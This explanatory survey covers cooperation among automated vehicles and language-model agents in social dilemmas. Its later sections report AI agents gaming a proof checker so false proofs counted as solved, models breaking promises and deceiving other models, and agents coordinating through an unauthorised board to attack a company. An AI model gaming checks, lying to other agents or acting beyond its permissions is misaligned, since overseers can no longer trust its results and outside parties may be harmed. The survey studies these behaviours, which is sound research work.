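The MegaVanderTest put 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of these vehicles, which drove differently from the surrounding traffic in one of four lanes. Roadside cameras and other equipment tracked every vehicle and recorded smaller swings in speed and smaller differences in speed between vehicles. The car followed an explicit control rule, not a policy learned from reward. The finding is valuable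 because it comes from real traffic, but it concerns one car's effect on the traffic around it, not the combined effect of all 100.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learned controllers for the same task, designed to reduce the energy that traffic uses when only a small percentage of vehicles are automated. The simulator replays recorded highway trips in a single lane, so the researchers added a model of lane changes fitted to real data.

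Lane changes matter because drivers are tempted to cut into the gap that damps the wave. Suppose traffic moves at 10 metres per second and each ordinary car takes up 25 metres of road, including the space in front of it. A driver who moves into the gap gets ahead by one place and saves about 2.5 seconds. The automated car then has to drop back 25 metres to restore the gap, so it and everyone behind it in the lane lose 2.5 seconds. Ten such drivers would delay the automated car's passengers by 25 seconds.

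A car rewarded only for its own travel time would therefore close the gap, and the wave would return. If it were rewarded for smooth traffic instead, it would keep reopening the gap, which would delay its passengers. An owner might accept this because the delay is small and steadier driving probably saves some energy. Other drivers would still have an incentive to move into the gap.

### Robotaxis become more assertive

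Companies that run driverless taxis have to choose how readily their cars give way. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Waymo considered this necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt the traffic around them.

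This is the trade-off in the table of stalls and collisions. Ludwick described a driving style but not how Waymo trains its cars, so his remarks are not evidence that the cars learned that style from self-play or from a reward function that gives weight to other people's interests.

Most evidence of what changed on the street is anecdotal. A pedestrian told the Wall Street Journal that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he walked past its front. The presenter of WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the newspaper's reporter, mentioned abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

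Crash figures are more systematic. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports a 96% lower rate of injury crashes at intersections, where deciding who goes first matters most. According to Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans*, a reinsurer found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than with human drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than with modern cars that have driver-assistance systems. Insurance Business cautions that Waymo operates mainly in cities and has a short history.

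These comparisons suggest that the cars crash much less than people do. Measuring the effect of the new driving style would require comparing the same cars on similar streets before and after the change, which these comparisons do not do. Crash and claims data also omit the other side of the trade-off, such as the time other drivers spend stuck behind a stationary car.

### Standoffs between driverless cars

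On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video in which two of them appear to have hit each other and a third, coming the other way, has stopped. Waymo said that two empty cars made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Staff then drove the cars away manually. If Waymo's account is right, the cars stopped because of a collision, so "standoff" is a little misleading.

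An incident in Miami Beach looks more like the two-car example. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video in which two driverless Waymos sit motionless at a junction while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one turns right and the other is free to go. The video does not show why they stopped, and Waymo did not immediately comment. Robotaxis can also stall when they are not waiting for another car. In March 2026, witnesses in Culver City, California, saw Waymos repeatedly get stuck while turning right at one junction, and FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* gives the cause as unknown.

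A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out the traffic lights that decide who goes first at many junctions. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had successfully handled 7,000 dark lights. But a car occasionally asks for confirmation before it proceeds, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). A check that causes a short wait at one broken light could hold up many cars when the lights fail across a city. Waymo said it would update the software.

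Encounters between robotaxis will become more common as fleets grow. If 1% of cars belong to one fleet and cars meet at random, 1 encounter in 10,000 is between two cars from that fleet, and at 10% it is 1 in 100. Two cars with the same software are more likely than two human drivers to hesitate in the same way, but their hesitation should also be the easiest to fix. Their operator could have them exchange a message, or give each car a number and let the car with the lower number go first. Cars from competing companies would need a common rule that human drivers could also follow.

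## Language-model agents in social dilemmas

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. An agent built on one is a program that describes a situation to the model in words and carries out the action in the model's reply. Unlike cars from rival companies, which need a fixed common rule because they cannot discuss every junction, these agents can bargain, make promises and complain to one another. They also enter a social dilemma with habits that the game's designer did not choose.

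### How incentives reach a language model

The agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest started with no knowledge and learned everything from rewards. A language model's behaviour has several sources:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. This includes stories of generosity and betrayal, as well as textbook solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma.
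- In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers or on people's ratings, usually to make it helpful and polite.
- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes whatever scored well more likely.
- The prompt, which is the text the model receives in use, can describe a game, list the payoffs and state a goal.

The first three change the model's parameters, but the prompt does not. A payoff in a prompt is therefore not a reward in the sense used so far. A Q-learner that gets 4 for defecting changes its estimate for defection, while a language model that reads that defection yields 4 only gains information. How it uses that information depends on the goal in the prompt or, if there is none, on its earlier training. The model can still adapt during a game if its prompt includes a record of past rounds, but its parameters do not change.

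If an experiment's prompt tells a model to maximise its own points and the model defects in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it has followed its instructions. Defection is better evidence of a selfish tendency from training when the prompt states no goal.

### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a problem much like Commons Harvest. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, nothing grows back. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. The instructions explained the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation.

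Each of the five agents can take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. If one takes an extra ton, the lake is 2 tons short the next month. If all five then reduce their catch equally to refill it, the agent that took extra loses 0.4 tons but still gains 0.6 tons overall, while the other four lose 1.6 tons in total.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each of three versions, and counted how often the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku used up the resource in the first month every time. This is bad even for a selfish agent, because each agent got 20 units on average instead of the 120 it could have taken over the year.

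The smaller models' failures look more like poor planning than greed. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch without group discussion. No model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time, and the models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer in the simulation. Discussion also helped, since the stronger models overused the resource by 22% when they could not talk.

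Adding one sentence to each agent's memory extended survival by four months on average. The sentence contained a sustainable limit and a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Piatti and colleagues connect this with universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But many of the agents could not reliably calculate the limit themselves, so the improvement may have come from being given the number.

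Cooperation was also fragile. In another test with GPT-4o, four agents had three months to establish a sustainable routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch from 66 to 35 units. In one successful run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

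In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They found signs that the reasoning models cooperate less, the opposite of what we would expect if poor planning caused the collapse.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, the kind used earlier to study punishment. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pool, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without, each with its own pool. In the group with sanctions, they could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The prompt did not state a goal.

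If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes nothing saves 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens. It would lose 18 tokens if each of the other six spent one token to punish it. The agents could therefore deter free-riding by spending only one token each, if they were willing to.

The table gives averages per round. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Each model had five runs, except o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting, which had one each.

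| Model | Contribution | Free-riding | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five are reasoning models, and they contributed less. But the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates what the table shows. The heavy free-riding comes mainly from the two o1 models, one of which was run only once. o3-mini never free-rode on its medium setting, and its average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether the results held with different game settings and a different prompt, but only for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini.

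The payoffs also show how much enforcement can reduce earnings. Without punishment, an agent would average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. GPT-4o never punished, and its payoff almost exactly matches this formula. o3-mini on its high setting should have earned 47.5 tokens by the same formula, but it earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably accounts for the difference, since each token spent on it destroys three more. People in an earlier experiment with the same design punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

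### Newer models and better rules

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player can gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

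In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected, including Qwen3-30B and a version of Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. A model therefore does not need to reason at length to defect. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it still free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, agree on payments in a contract, or let a mediator act for them. A mediator is a program with a published rule, such as "cooperate if both players delegate to me, and otherwise defect". In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If one player delegates to this mediator, the other gets 2 by delegating too but only 1 by defecting. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts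 themselves and voted on which to use.

The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0%, if everyone defects, to 100%, if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others.

| Rules | Models equally common | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
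| New partners, with their recent actions | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' actions too | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

All these rules can support full cooperation in theory, although Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker result for the simpler reputation system. The models handled reputation especially badly. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history, so agents had no reason to build a good record. Adding information about earlier partners made the results worse.

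Contracts produced the highest average scores, but the models did not benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They ran each combination of models and rules only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single pairing's result.

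Another way to encourage cooperation is to tell an agent that its partner is similar to it. Suppose that in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, cooperating earns 2s on average and defecting earns s + 3(1 − s), so cooperation is better when s is above 3/4. This reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence about its partner's, but an agent that takes the partner's choice as given would still defect.

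*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that information about similarity can increase cooperation, but the effect depends on the model and the game. Cooperation was hardest to achieve in the public goods game, where Claude stopped cooperating altogether and only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%. Cooperation was already common in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium even without this information.

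### Why the studies disagree

GPT-4o appears in three of these studies, so it helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the experiment.

| | GovSim | Public goods with sanctions | *CoopEval*, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | neutral instructions | none | maximise own points |
| Length | up to 12 months | 15 rounds | one round |
| Response to defectors | discussion, lower catches | rewards, punishments, leaving the group | none |
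| GPT-4o's result | resource lasted in 8 of 15 runs | no free-riding | about 80% free-riding in public goods |

GPT-4o never free-rode in one public goods game but often did in another. The games differed in their prompts, their length and whether punishment was possible, and no experiment here changes these one at a time. Calling a model cooperative or selfish means little without these details.

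The value of communication probably also depends on what agents stand to gain by lying. In GovSim, discussion helped agents agree on limits. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises when it benefits them. Self-interest does not explain every lie, though. In the paper's five-player games, the rate of lies that hurt both the liar and the group averaged 3% for GPT-5 and 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

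### When payoffs become training rewards

The models in these studies did not learn from their scores after the game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using the payoffs as rewards. Their policy-gradient method compares each game with several others that have the same starting conditions. Each agent played against itself and learned from its own reward.

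One of the games was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompt left out its name and called the actions A and B. All the models began with higher rewards than mutual defection gives, then drifted towards defection. Pretraining and fine-tuning had given them some tendency to cooperate, but ordinary reinforcement learning removed it, as it did with the much smaller independent learners.

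Another game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players have ten coins to divide, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

If both players ask for all ten coins, they get payoffs of 50 and 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the payoffs are 100 and 0, an average of 50, and over many rounds the players can expect to take turns getting the larger payoff. By asking for everything instead, the player with the losing hand gains 5 and reduces the other player's payoff by 50. After ordinary training, agents told each other honestly which hand they held, then both asked for all the coins.

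Piche and colleagues compared this with a team reward and with Advantage Alignment, the learning-aware method that builds reciprocity into the learning rule. All the agents in this comparison used Qwen-2.5-7B, and each method had eight training runs. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with individual rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 |
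| Two agents with a team reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team reward and individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two learning-aware agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Learning-aware and individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Learning-aware and team reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The team reward worked almost perfectly until the agents met an unfamiliar, selfish agent. The learning-aware agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation to protect themselves from exploitation, and they took some advantage of partners that always cooperated.

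Piche and colleagues report that two of the eight training runs behind their average ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum. The method therefore seems to work well in most runs and fail completely in the others, so a designer would have to test each trained agent before using it.

More capable models could also be exploited. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, on its low reasoning setting. The Qwen agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano was similarly vulnerable in a single run. A new agent trained against a fixed learning-aware agent learned to cooperate instead, because it could not earn more by exploiting its opponent.

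Prompting was less effective than training. An untrained model told to reciprocate did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not cooperate reliably in Trust-and-Split or in a similar game without messages.

The learning-aware method has not yet worked with another family of models. Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, and all three runs broke down into malformed output. Training also requires information about the other agents' rewards, which competing companies might not share. All the games had only two players.

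These results seem to conflict with *CoopEval*, where competition made a simulated population more cooperative in repeated games. But that population could only shift between six existing models, some of which already reciprocated. Training can produce new policies, including ones that exploit or abandon reciprocity. A market in which users choose among fixed models might therefore become more cooperative, even though training each model on its own profits would make the market less cooperative.

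### A hundred agents and a faulty proof check

A group can also go wrong when its payoffs measure the wrong thing. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The agents could send messages, post on a public board and read accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions were to work together and not to cheat.

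One agent discovered that the automatic check could accept a submission without a real proof. The system added accepted submissions to the library, where other agents could see the trick, and some agents also passed it on in messages. By then the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. Within about 27 minutes of the discovery, the remaining 34 problems also counted as solved, so the official score nearly doubled without any new mathematics.

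About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw from the start, and another 5% did so after first following the rules. Competition made honest work harder because the first accepted submission closed a problem to everyone else. An agent that spent an hour on a real proof could lose the problem to one that submitted a false proof in a minute. Each false proof imposed an externality on the other agents, but the score counted it as a success. A team reward based on the same score would not have helped, since it would have rewarded every agent for the false proofs.

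About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, though nobody had told them to police the others. They examined suspicious proofs, warned other agents, filed reports and suggested ways to repair the check. Some stopped working in protest. The remaining 62% never noticed the flaw. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats, but they could not delete a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was monitoring their reports in real time.

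Suppose an agent earns 1 point for an accepted proof, but if the proof is false, a report leads with probability d to the agent losing that point and being fined f points. A false proof then earns 1 − d − df points on average, so cheating loses points only if f is greater than (1 − d)/d. If half of all false proofs were penalized, the fine would have to be more than 1 point. In the DeepMind experiment, d was zero, and more reports could not have raised it.

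Letting agents impose the penalties themselves would also give them a reason to penalize correct proofs, because an agent racing to solve problems first gains whenever a rival's proof is removed. A safer rule might let any agent report a proof but leave the decision to a stronger checker or a person with no stake in the race.

Agents can also cooperate in ways that nobody designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research nonprofit and an outside researcher, describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The causes are unsettled. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses: trained agreeableness, examples of solidarity in human writing, and rewards for shared goals.
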